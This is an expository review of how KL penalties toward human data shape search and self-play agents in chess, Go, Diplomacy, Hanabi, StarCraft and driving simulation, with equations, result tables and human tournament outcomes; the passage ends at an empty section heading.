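| 0.5 | 0.07 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 57.1 | 94% | 96% |

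For the 1900 model and for Go, every setting from c = 10 to c = 1 improved both accuracy and strength. At c = 0.5, the search still won more games, but only at this setting did it match human moves less often than plain imitation. The gains in accuracy are small, at most about one move in a hundred, but well outside the margin of error of roughly 0.1 points. The search also better predicted the whole range of moves people might play, as measured by the probability it assigned to the moves they chose.

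Earlier work on chess had found that search made predictions of human moves worse. Jacob and colleagues attributed the difference from their own results to search parameters, because the earlier work had used a standard engine's settings. Search without a human prior predicts human moves poorly. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program trained by self-play, matched the professionals' moves only 35% to 43% of the time, depending on the size of its network.

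A search for winning moves predicts people better than a model trained to predict them, most likely because people search too. The best gain increased with rating, from 0.2 points for players rated 1100 to 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900, and stronger players presumably plan further ahead. The gain was also larger when players had more time. For players rated 1900, it rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 in games with fifteen minutes each and fifteen seconds more per move, although the sample of slow games was small.

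The strongest Maia model plays well below the 1900-rated people it imitates in all but the fastest games. The win rates suggest that search could close that gap, but in these experiments the researchers played the improved versions only against the networks themselves, not against people.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Seven players command armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each turn, all players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal the orders together. A unit can hold, move, support another unit or convoy an army across water. These rules make it hard to win without help from other players.

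If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 59%, 33% and 8%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before writing their orders. Jacob and colleagues studied the *no-press* version, which has no messages, so players must infer from the board and past orders who is likely to cooperate.

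Tree search does not suit Diplomacy because the players move at the same time, whereas a chess player sees the opponent's last move before replying. The value of an order depends on the other players' unrevealed orders, and a predictable player is easy to exploit, as in rock-paper-scissors. The search has to find a policy for every player at once, and those policies may need to be random.

### How piKL-hedge works

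*piKL-hedge* adapts *hedge*, a standard algorithm for games with simultaneous moves. In hedge, simulated players face each other repeatedly, and each shifts probability towards the actions that would have scored higher so far. piKL-hedge adds a penalty for moving away from a human policy. Later work used piKL-hedge in self-play training and applied it to text.

Each player i has the utility

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ_i KL(π_i ‖ ρ_i),

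where π_−i stands for the other players' policies, u_i is the expected reward and ρ_i is the reference policy. This is the reverse KL. Jacob and colleagues chose it because it simplifies the analysis.

On each turn of Diplomacy, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each of the seven players, draw up to 30 likely actions from a network that imitates people. An action is a full set of orders for that player's units.
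2. Give each action a running total V(a), starting at zero.
3. Compute every player's current policy from the totals, using the update rule below.
4. Sample one action for each player from these policies.
5. For each player, work out what every candidate action would have earned against the actions the others just sampled, and add the result to its total. A second network, trained on human games, estimates these rewards.
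6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, 512 times in these experiments.
7. Average each player's policies over all the repetitions, and choose the real orders from the agent's own average.

The update rule gives the policy after t repetitions:

π(a) ∝ exp( η [ V(a) + tλ log ρ(a) ] / (1 + tλη) ),

where η is a learning rate. With λ = 0, this is ordinary hedge, exp(ηV(a)), and the human policy has no influence beyond the choice of candidates. With λ above zero, write V(a) as t times the average reward r̄(a). As t grows, the 1 in the denominator stops mattering and the expression approaches

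ρ(a) exp( r̄(a)/λ ),

up to normalisation. This is the solution to the penalised objective from the first section, with the average reward in place of a fixed one.

In the earlier example, the reference was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the rewards were (0, 1, 2). At λ = 0.25 and η = 1, the algorithm starts from equal probabilities and reaches (0.16, 0.28, 0.55) after one repetition and (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) after ten. The limit is (0.002, 0.035, 0.962), as in that example's table. In a real game, the rewards shift as the other players adapt, so the policies may swing back and forth. Averaging the policies smooths out these swings, and the guarantees below apply to the averages.

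### Two guarantees

The first theorem limits how far the average policy π̄_i can move from the reference. After T repetitions,

KL(π̄_i ‖ ρ_i) ≤ (1/λ_i) ( R_i/T + D_i ).

D_i is an upper bound on the range of the player's rewards. R_i is the player's *regret*, the total penalised utility it lost by not using the best single policy from the start. For a small enough η, regret grows only as fast as log T, so R_i/T approaches zero as T grows and the bound approaches D_i/λ_i.

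The proof compares the player's choices with using the reference policy throughout, which would have incurred no penalty. Any other policy can gain at most D_i more per repetition, so a player with low regret cannot have incurred an average penalty much above D_i. The bound follows because the KL of an average policy is never more than the average of the KLs.

This bound holds for any number of players and any rewards, but it is loose. Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1, so at λ = 0.1 the bound is 10. A policy that always took an action people choose once in 22,000 turns would satisfy it. The theorem shows how distance scales with λ, but experiments are needed to tell whether the play looks human.

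The second theorem covers two-player zero-sum games. There, the average policies approach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than

max( λ_1 β_1, λ_2 β_2 )

by changing policy alone. β_i is log(1/ρ_i(a)) for the action the reference is least likely to take. The logic is that the policies are in exact equilibrium once the penalties count, so a change that brings more reward must cost at least as much in penalty, and no policy can cost more than λ_i β_i. If people choose the rarest action once in a thousand times, β_i is 6.9. A player could then gain at most 0.007 at λ = 0.001, but up to 0.69 at λ = 0.1. If the reference gives any action zero probability, β_i is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

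The two theorems imply a trade-off, since a larger λ keeps play closer to the reference but allows a larger error. Jacob and colleagues show this trade-off in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide coins among several fields and the higher bid wins each field. Their reference picks every action equally often, and in that special case piKL-hedge finds a *quantal response equilibrium*, a model of imperfect players who make larger mistakes less often.

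Diplomacy has seven players, so the second theorem does not apply to it. For such games even ordinary hedge guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

### Results in Diplomacy

The researchers tested the agents' predictions on 226 human games and measured their strength in two ways. In one, a single agent played against six copies of the imitation policy. In the other, they filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, with a separate pool for each value of λ. Each pool held five earlier agents, the imitation policy, piKL-hedge and an agent that used *regret matching*, a close relative of hedge, to search without a penalty.

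| λ | Score against six imitation policies | Score in the pool | Regret matching in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| 0 (hedge) | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge was stronger than the imitation policy and predicted people's orders about as accurately. Jacob and colleagues put its score at 1.4 times that of the imitation policy, although the table gives 21.1%, compared with 14.3% for an equal player, which is a ratio closer to 1.5. The gain was limited, and the same agent did badly in the pool, where regret matching scored more than twice as much.

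At λ = 0.001, the agent beat unpenalised search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy, according to the paper's summary. Its lead against the imitation policies (52.7% to 46.5%) is fairly clear, but its lead in the pool (32.9% to 31.3%) is not, because each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points and λ = 0.001 was the best of several values tried.

Even the unpenalised searches in this comparison kept some resemblance to human play, because they chose among actions proposed by the imitation network and scored them with a value network trained on human games. Agents trained through self-play were much less like humans. One that started from scratch predicted 29.1% of human orders, and one that started from human data predicted 37.8%. As in the translation games, starting from human data did not keep the agent close to human play during later training.

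In chess and Go, search had predicted human moves better than imitation, but in Diplomacy the penalty did not make piKL-hedge a clearly better predictor than imitation. This may be because piKL-hedge looked only one turn ahead, which would add little if search improves prediction by reproducing how people plan.

### Why a mild penalty can raise strength

The penalty restricts what the search can do, and in chess and Go it reduced playing strength. The win rate in both games rose at every step as the penalty weakened. In Diplomacy, the score against imitation policies peaked at λ = 0.001 and fell as the penalty weakened further.

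The other players probably account for much of this difference. Unpenalised search looks for an equilibrium, so it assumes that all seven players try only to maximise their own scores, which the six imitation policies do not do. With the penalty, the search's forecast of each opponent also stays near human play, so it plans against opponents more like the ones it will meet. Chess does not require this forecast because a good move remains good against any opponent. The gain was about six points against six human-like opponents and less than two in a pool where many opponents searched for equilibria themselves, which fits this explanation.

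Hanabi, a cooperative card game, gives more direct evidence. Players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited number of hints. The best possible score is 25. The search that Jacob and colleagues used assumes that the partner follows a policy learned from human games. When only one player searched, this was true, and a penalty with λ = 0.5 raised the average score from 20.6 to 21.2. When both searched, the assumption was false, and the same penalty raised the average from 20.2 to 23.1 because it kept each player closer to what the other expected.

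With one searcher, the partner behaved exactly as assumed, so the small gain there needs another explanation, which may be errors in the search's value estimates. Without a penalty, the search chooses the action with the highest estimate, even if that estimate is too high. The penalty means that it takes a larger error to move the search away from a common human action.

In Hanabi, search without a penalty predicted only 25% of human moves, compared with 64% for imitation. With a penalty of λ = 10, search predicted human moves about as accurately as imitation did, but two players using search averaged 15.2 points, compared with 8.8 for two imitation policies. The useful values of λ are much larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi's rewards cover a much wider range.

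A human reference can also raise strength by helping an agent discover good strategies. DeepMind's AlphaStar used a KL penalty for this purpose in 2019, in the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it will do worse at first. Random experiments will almost never produce the thousands of correct decisions needed to make aircraft effective, so an agent trained by self-play stops building them.

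AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained for reward against a large collection of its own current and past versions, with a constant penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. It also earned extra reward for following build orders, the sequences in which players construct units and buildings, taken from human games. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers added these uses of human data one at a time:

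| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reward training | 936 |
| Reward training from the imitation weights | 1020 |
| The same with the KL penalty | 1400 |
| The same with human build orders | 1540 |

Starting training from weights learned from human games added only 84 Elo points to plain imitation. The penalty added another 380, enough for the agent to score about 90% against the version without it. The penalty helped because it kept the agent using human strategies long enough for training to improve them. Human conventions were not the reason, since two-player StarCraft II is zero-sum. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, while the imitation policy alone ranked above 84%.

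### Later human-like chess models

Since 2022, most of the progress in predicting chess players has come from better imitation. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate Maia models with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced Allie, which treats a game as a text whose words are moves. The newest model, Maia-3, comes from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*. They compared all of these on the same 884,049 positions from fast online games, across all levels of skill:

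| Model | Parameters (millions) | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating | 92 | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 | no | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 | no | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest | 5 | no | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest | 79 | no | 57.1% |

Maia-3 gained 5.5 points over Maia without search, several times what search had added to the original models. Part of the improvement comes from a longer input. Maia and Maia-2 use only the current position, while Maia-3 also uses the previous seven, which can reveal what a player is planning. Monroe and colleagues found that this history helped substantially, and that their model's lead over earlier models was largest for strong players. Search had also helped most for strong players, so better imitation may be capturing some of the same planning.

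Search still matters for playing strength. Allie learned from 91 million human games to predict the next move, the result and how long a person would think. Its search runs more playouts in positions where it predicts people would think longer, averaging 50 per move. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess, setting Allie to each opponent's rating. Without search, Allie's results differed from its opponents' level by an average of 127 Elo points. A fixed 50 playouts per move cut the gap to 80, and varying the number cut it to 49.

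The difference was greatest against the strongest opponents. Against those rated 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search, 2318 with the fixed search and 2528 with the variable one. Its search used only networks trained on human games, so the extra strength came from neither self-play nor a stronger engine. The two kinds of search predicted human moves equally well, at 55.9%, so prediction accuracy alone would not have revealed the 210-point difference in strength. Against opponents rated 1100, the variable search made Allie about 100 points too strong. Players also complained of blunders late in the game, though they knew they were facing a program.

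In Go, KataGo's developers released a network in July 2024 that predicts the moves of players of different ranks and historical periods. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes using it alongside the program's ordinary search to make the program play more like a human. One example setting in the release notes produces very strong play, possibly slightly beyond the best humans, while still leaning towards human style.

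## Diplodocus: self-play training held close to human play

A search with a KL penalty improves each decision, but the networks it uses are still trained only on human games. AlphaZero becomes strong by training on the results of its own searches. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tried this in Diplomacy with DORA, an agent trained without human data.

In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat five leading human players, averaging 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where equal players average 14.3%, one DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an older agent that searches with networks trained on human games. But one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. DORAs trained from different random seeds also did poorly against each other. When one copy from one seed played six from another, it scored 7.5%, or 3.2% with the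 seeds swapped.

This is partly because an order to support another player's move works only if that player makes exactly that move. Any habit about who attacks and who supports can therefore be stable within a group, but an outsider with different habits wastes its orders.

### Starting from human data is not enough

The same researchers also started self-play from networks trained on human games. In one version, training changed the network that proposes candidate orders to the search. In another, the original imitation network always made the proposals during training games. The table gives the score of one agent against six SearchBots.

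| Training updates | Proposals change | Proposals stay human |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | – | 36.3% |
| 100,000 | 20.5% | 34.3% |
| 300,000 | 18.6% | 28.4% |

Human data gave both agents a better start than DORA's. As training continued, the first agent lost two points, which is within the margin of error, while the second lost about eight. Keeping the proposed orders human slowed the drift but did not stop it, because the search could still choose any of them and the value network kept learning from those choices.

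Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, ran a more controlled test in two-player Hanabi, starting every run from the same imitation policy and changing only the weight on a forward KL penalty. That weight ranges from 0 to 1, and the reward objective has the remaining weight, so the penalty weights here are not comparable with λ elsewhere.

| Penalty weight | Human moves predicted | Perfect games out of 5,000 |
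|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 |

The imitation policy predicted 67.4%. Training without a penalty halved that figure. The resulting agent scored better with a copy of itself than the imitation policy did with its own copy, but it did badly when paired with the imitation policy. It also played fewer perfect games than any of the penalised agents, so leaving human conventions did not lead to better ones.

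### A mixture of human-like players

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues built a new agent, Diplodocus, by putting a modified version of piKL-hedge inside the training loop. This search penalises each simulated player for departing from the human policy, and they made two changes to it.

The first replaces the single λ with a probability distribution. In each repetition of the search, every simulated player draws a λ from this distribution and uses it in piKL-hedge's usual update rule. The rule uses each action's average reward so far, which does not depend on the player's own λ, so the same averages work for every λ.

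The other players can be read as a mixture of people, where those with a high λ play much like the imitation policy and those with a low λ choose more carefully. The mixture also makes large mistakes more often than a single λ that makes small mistakes equally often. Suppose people choose each of two orders half the time, and one of them lowers the expected score by 0.05. A player with λ = 0.1 still picks the worse order 38% of the time. At λ = 0.01 this falls to 0.7%, and at lower values it is practically zero. An equal mixture of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 picks it 9.6% of the time, as would a single λ of about 0.022. If the worse order lowers the expected score by 0.2 instead, the mixture still picks it 3% of the time, but the single λ picks it only about once in 8,000.

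For piKL-hedge, Jacob and colleagues had proved results about policies averaged over the whole search. Bakhtin and colleagues prove a stronger result for two-player zero-sum games, where the policies themselves converge to the only equilibrium of the penalised game, so copies playing rock-paper-scissors would stop cycling. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slower when λ is small, and the result does not cover seven-player games.

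### Assuming one λ and playing another

The second change separates how human-like the agent is from how human-like it expects others to be. The search draws λ from the mixture for every seat, including the agent's own, because the other players do not know they are facing an unusual player. After the search, the agent chooses its real orders from the policy for a low λ.

| λ assumed for everyone | λ the agent plays | Result |
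|---|---|---|
| very large | very large | imitation |
| very large | 0 | best response to imitation |
| 0 | 0 | equilibrium, as in plain self-play |
| mixture from 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.0001 | Diplodocus |

With a single λ, a designer can move only between imitation and equilibrium. On the narrow road from the first section, where people keep right 90% of the time, a low λ for everyone allows two copies of the agent to settle on driving on the left. If the agent instead assumes a high λ for the other driver and uses a low λ for itself, it expects the other driver to keep right and almost always keeps right too.

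A best response to the imitation policy would be ideal if that policy modeled people perfectly, but it makes serious blunders more often than people do, and a policy trained against it can learn to rely on them. Having the simulated players also pursue reward to some degree removes many of those blunders.

During play, Diplodocus used an equal mixture of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for the other players and 0.0001 for itself. On the first turn it used higher values for both itself and the others, to make its openings as varied as people's.

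### The training loop

The reference policy came from about 46,000 online games, using only the orders of players in the top half of the ratings. The policy and value networks also started from human data. Training then repeated these steps:

1. In the current position, sample orders for each player from the policy network and keep up to 50 candidates.
2. Run the penalised search for 256 repetitions, using the value network to score the positions that the orders lead to.
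3. Store the position, the resulting policies and the estimated values.
4. Choose each player's orders from the policy for a randomly drawn λ, with an occasional random candidate, and move to the next position.
5. Train the value network towards the values from the search.
6. Train the policy network to predict the search's policy for a random λ.
7. Send the updated networks to the machines that play the games.

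The value update in step 5 follows the rule

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α ( r + γ Σ σ(a) V(f(s, a)) ).

Here V(s) is the estimated value of position s, σ(a) is the probability the search gives to a full set of orders a for all seven players, and f(s, a) is the position those orders produce. The term r is any score earned on reaching that position, γ discounts later scores, and α sets the size of the step. If V(s) is 0.20 and the next position is worth 0.24 on average under the search's probabilities, a step with α = 0.1 raises V(s) to 0.204. In practice, training makes the same correction to the value network by gradient descent and estimates the sum from samples.

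The value network therefore learns to estimate how a position turns out among players who resemble people but blunder less, whereas a network trained on the results of human games estimates how it turns out when people make their usual mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of stalemate lines, defensive formations that hold only if the defender gives accurate orders.

The random λ in steps 4 and 6 keeps both ordinary human orders and more optimized ones among the candidates, and trains the networks on the positions that follow from either. Diplodocus did not need a separate procedure to discover new orders, as DORA had, because the human reference already supplied enough variety.

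The penalty applies only inside the search, and the networks learn from the search's output. The human reference policy stays fixed, so the penalty pulls every search towards it however long training runs. The penalty also applies in the positions that self-play reaches, including ones that never occurred in the human games. A later driving paper, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), puts the penalty in the training loss instead, but also applies it to the situations the trained policy encounters.

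### The agent pool

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. They tested each version separately in 1,000 games, filling the seats at random from that version and eight other agents.

| Agent | How it trained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | penalised self-play | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | penalised self-play | 28% |
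| DNVI-NPU | plain self-play from human data, human proposals | 20% |
| BRBot | best response to imitation | 18% |
| DNVI | plain self-play from human data | 15% |
| HedgeBot | human data only, with unpenalised search | 14% |
| DORA | plain self-play from scratch | 13% |

Each score has a standard error of about one point. Plain self-play from human data did no better than HedgeBot, which had no self-play training, so self-play produced a large gain only with the penalty. But the pool probably suits Diplodocus, because five of its eight agents use the same kind of penalised search.

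Adding that search to networks trained on human games only at decision time brought little or no improvement in the pool. Most of the gain came from using the search during training. Over the course of training, Diplodocus-High became much stronger against six HedgeBots and still predicted human orders well, while DORA and DNVI did far worse on both measures.

### The tournament

The researchers then ran 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The people played anonymously and knew that one of the seven players was an AI, but not which one. They were paid by the hour instead of with prizes, to discourage collusion.

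The Elo ratings below account for opponents' strength and the country each player drew. The ranks are among the 43 people and agents that played at least five games.

| Player | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
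| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Two people had higher average scores than either Diplodocus, but one had played two games and the other only one.

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. Its lead over BRBot is at most four points, with a standard error of nearly six. Its lead over DORA is 13 or 14 points, with a standard error of five, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The tournament therefore supports using human data in some form, but the evidence for preferring penalised self-play to a best response to imitation comes more from the agent pool.

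In about the first 80 games, the contractor running the tournament also mistakenly stopped games early more often than the rules allowed. To limit their length, each game was supposed to stop at random, with a 20% chance each year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance each year from 1913. The agents had trained under these rules, and players had planned around them.

Three expert players each reviewed 28 games, seven from each agent, without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like as an ally. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" while the other two thought it exceptional or very strong.

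Their comments illustrate the mismatch with people. DORA started conflicts with several neighbours at once and seemed to misjudge what people would do next. BRBot kept issuing support orders to nearly everyone around it, and many of these orders made no sense. One expert pointed out that offering an alliance to every neighbour is the same as offering it to none. Such orders may have worked on the imitation policy that BRBot trained with, though nobody tested this directly.

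### The same idea with Hanabi partners

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied both changes to Hanabi in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They first trained an imitation policy on about 240,000 online games. They then generated new games by penalised search, with λ drawn from values near 1, 2, 5 and 10, and trained a partner model on these games. The model takes λ as an input, so changing λ adjusts its skill. Two copies playing together averaged 21.8 points at λ = 10 and 22.7 at λ = 1, compared with 19.7 for plain imitation.

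Next they trained an agent to respond well to this model, with a penalty of only λ = 0.1 on the agent itself. During play, the agent also used a strongly penalised search to avoid bad mistakes in unfamiliar positions. They compared this agent with an unpenalised best response to plain imitation.

With 56 people of mixed ability, the new agent averaged 17.2 points and the best response 16.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Human experts paired with the same people averaged 14.5. In a second experiment, with expert partners only, the new agent averaged 22.2 points and the best response 21.2, with perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games. The p-values for these differences were 0.097 and 0.058, so the evidence that the new agent is better is suggestive at best. Both agents had averaged about 23 points with the models they trained with, so they lost about six points when playing with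 the mixed group, far more than any difference between the two methods.

The method also needs a good reference. Dizdarević and colleagues compared several methods with only 1,000 two-player games available for training. They tested the resulting agents with stand-ins for people, which were agents trained with a penalty and data from over 100,000 games. Penalised self-play averaged 12.8 points, better than plain self-play (10.2) or imitation (2.1), but a best response to imitation reached 19.4. *Off-belief learning* scored highest, at 21.0. It uses no human data and trains agents not to depend on arbitrary conventions.

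Trained on so few games, the imitation policy predicted only 46% of human moves, and the penalty held the agent close to this poor model. Even so, penalised self-play fitted human moves better than off-belief learning did. A method can therefore be better than another at predicting people but much worse at playing with them.

### Removing the penalty gradually

Diplodocus keeps its penalty throughout training and play. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, instead used human data to choose where training begins and then let the penalty fade. Their game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. Each player scores 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 1 and the other player scores 0.

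The reference came from an experiment in which people played this game. The penalty was the KL divergence between the policy's and the people's long-run frequencies of taking each action after each outcome. Its weight started at 1 and fell tenfold every 1,000 steps, for 8,000 steps. At each weight, the algorithm adjusted both players' policies towards an equilibrium of the penalised game. By the end, the penalty's weight was almost zero, so the policies were close to an equilibrium of the original game.

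| Last round | People cooperate | Learned policy cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 86% | 83% |
| Only the other player defected | 35% | 48% |
| Only this player defected | 45% | 47% |
| Both defected | 13% | 14% |

The learned policy earned 0.48 per round when playing with a copy of itself, compared with 0.46 for the human policy. *Exploitability*, the most a player could gain if only that player changed policy, changed more. Gemp and colleagues give 0.47 for the human policy and 0.00014 for the learned one. The 0.47 looks about ten times too high if it is on the same scale as the scores. Given the probabilities in the table, the best reply to the human policy is to always cooperate. This earns about 0.51 per round, a gain of 0.05, which is still several hundred times the learned policy's exploitability.

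The table also suggests why such a small change could matter so much. People reward a cooperative partner by slightly more than the partner gives up by cooperating, so a partner can gain by cooperating more. The learned policy forgives a defection more often, which reduces that reward. Always cooperating and always defecting both earn close to 0.48 against it, so a partner has almost nothing to gain by changing how it plays.

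Starting near human play worked here, although it had failed in Diplomacy. An imitation policy is usually not an equilibrium, so self-play that starts from it without a penalty immediately moves away from it, possibly far. If the penalty fades slowly, the policy can first settle near human play and then follow the equilibrium as the weakening penalty changes the game. On the narrow road, for example, if two copies settle on the right at λ = 1, neither gains by switching sides as λ falls.

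However, the study used a much simpler game than Diplomacy, with two players and two actions. The algorithm knows the rules exactly and has no guarantee of convergence, and nobody tested the learned policy with people. Human data was also not essential for finding cooperation. When Gemp and colleagues replaced the human penalty with a fading bonus for varied behaviour, the same algorithm found a partly cooperative policy worth 0.47, while two other algorithms ended in constant defection, worth 0.33.

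## Driving: how much human data self-play needs

Drivers have their own destinations, but they rely on each other to follow shared habits about which side to keep to, how much of a gap to leave and who goes first. A reward for arriving without a crash doesn't specify most of these habits. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* points out that an agent with only that reward might arrive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Copies of one policy may also drive much closer together than people would accept, because each can count on the others to react as it would.

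Driving is also a good domain for measuring how much human data the penalty needs. A simulator can produce years of experience in hours, so researchers can keep the self-play the same and change only the amount of human driving data.

### A first attempt with 30 minutes of data

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained driving agents with the kind of penalty that had worked in Diplomacy. They called the method human-regularised PPO; PPO is a standard algorithm for reward training. Their data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second traffic scenes from several US cities.

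They trained an imitation policy ρ on 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving, and then trained a new policy π by self-play in the same scenes. A car earned 1 for reaching the spot where the recorded driver ended up and 0 otherwise. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. Training minimised

(1 − λ) L + λ KL(ρ ‖ π),

where L is the ordinary PPO loss, λ was 0.06 and the penalty is the forward KL.

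The researchers then gave each policy control of one random car in new scenes, while the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

| Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Plain self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The plain self-play policy collided in only 8.9% of test drives when it drove among copies of itself, so most of its collisions with recorded drivers came from the change of partner. The penalty roughly halved those collisions. This only matched the collision rate of imitation, but imitation reached its goal much less often. All of these collision rates are far too high for real use. The simulator ran at about 2,000 steps per second, which limited training to 200 scenes, and the policies were still improving when training ended.

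### From ten minutes to thirty hours

Two years later, the same two researchers and five others used a simulator nearly 200 times faster to vary the amount of data. They call their method *spiced self-play*. It works as follows:

1. Fit an imitation policy to 67, 200, 1,200 or 12,000 scenes, which is about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving. Use only the car that recorded each scene, which an expert was driving by hand.
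2. Freeze this policy as the reference.
3. Train a new policy from random weights through 20 billion steps of self-play. It earns 1 for arriving and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The loss also includes λ KL(ρ ‖ π), with λ = 0.075, in the situations that the new policy gets into.

At ten steps per second, this gives the policy about 63 years of driving experience. Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

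The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes, again among recorded drivers. They counted a collision as *at fault* if the policy's car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The last row shows SMART, an imitation model trained on the whole dataset.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
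| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions to a third. Increasing the data to 3 or 30 hours had no clear further effect on this measure, because the differences are within the margins of error.

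The penalty also made cars leave the road about twice as often. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had seen a similar rise and attributed it to the policy copying some of the reference's mistakes. With ten minutes of data, total collisions rose even though at-fault collisions fell. This is probably because the penalised car drives more slowly and the recorded cars, which cannot brake for it, hit it from behind.

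These drawbacks nearly cancel the benefit if every failure counts equally. The share of drives that reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road was 96.7% with no human data, 96.8% with 30 minutes and 97.6% with 30 hours. But the remaining collisions were much milder. The penalty cut the share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour from 23% to 2%. Serious injury becomes much more likely at that level.

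The penalty also slowed the cars, which may explain some of the gain. The average drive took 3.8 seconds without the penalty and 6.4 with it, while the recorded scenes last nine. Training discounts a reward by 1% for each 0.1-second step of delay, so arriving after 3.8 seconds earns 0.68 of the full reward and arriving after 6.4 seconds earns 0.53. This encourages the unpenalised policy to rush. In videos, the penalised cars left larger gaps and gave way at junctions, which looks like learning human conventions. But the experiment did not include a policy that drove slowly without human data, so it cannot show how much of the gain a simple speed limit would have achieved.

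### Why so little data could be enough

The reference policies drove poorly on their own, and the 30-minute one completed only 37% of drives without a collision or leaving the road. The trained policy did far better because it learned to drive from the reward and needed the reference mainly to choose among workable ways of driving. Even a weak penalty can determine which of several equally rewarded actions the policy favors, because those actions keep their relative probabilities from the reference.

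A small sample can settle many such choices if they come up often. A situation that occurs in one scene in a hundred has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 scenes, but only a 49% chance in 67. For one that occurs in one scene in 10,000, even 200 scenes give only a 2% chance. This may partly explain why ten minutes worked less well than thirty, and it suggests that conventions for rare situations would need much more data.

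In Hanabi, by contrast, penalised self-play did much worse than other methods when its reference was trained on few games. In driving, copying a bad manoeuvre often causes a crash, and the lost reward corrects the mistake. Much of a Hanabi hint's value depends on convention, so the reward does less to correct for a reference that has learned the convention badly.

The 30 minutes of human data also excludes the maps, starting positions and destinations, which came from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes totalling 125 hours. When self-play used only ten of these scenes, the at-fault rate was about 14% with or without the penalty. The policy therefore needed a wide range of real situations to practise in, even though it needed little human behaviour to copy.

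### What recorded drivers cannot test

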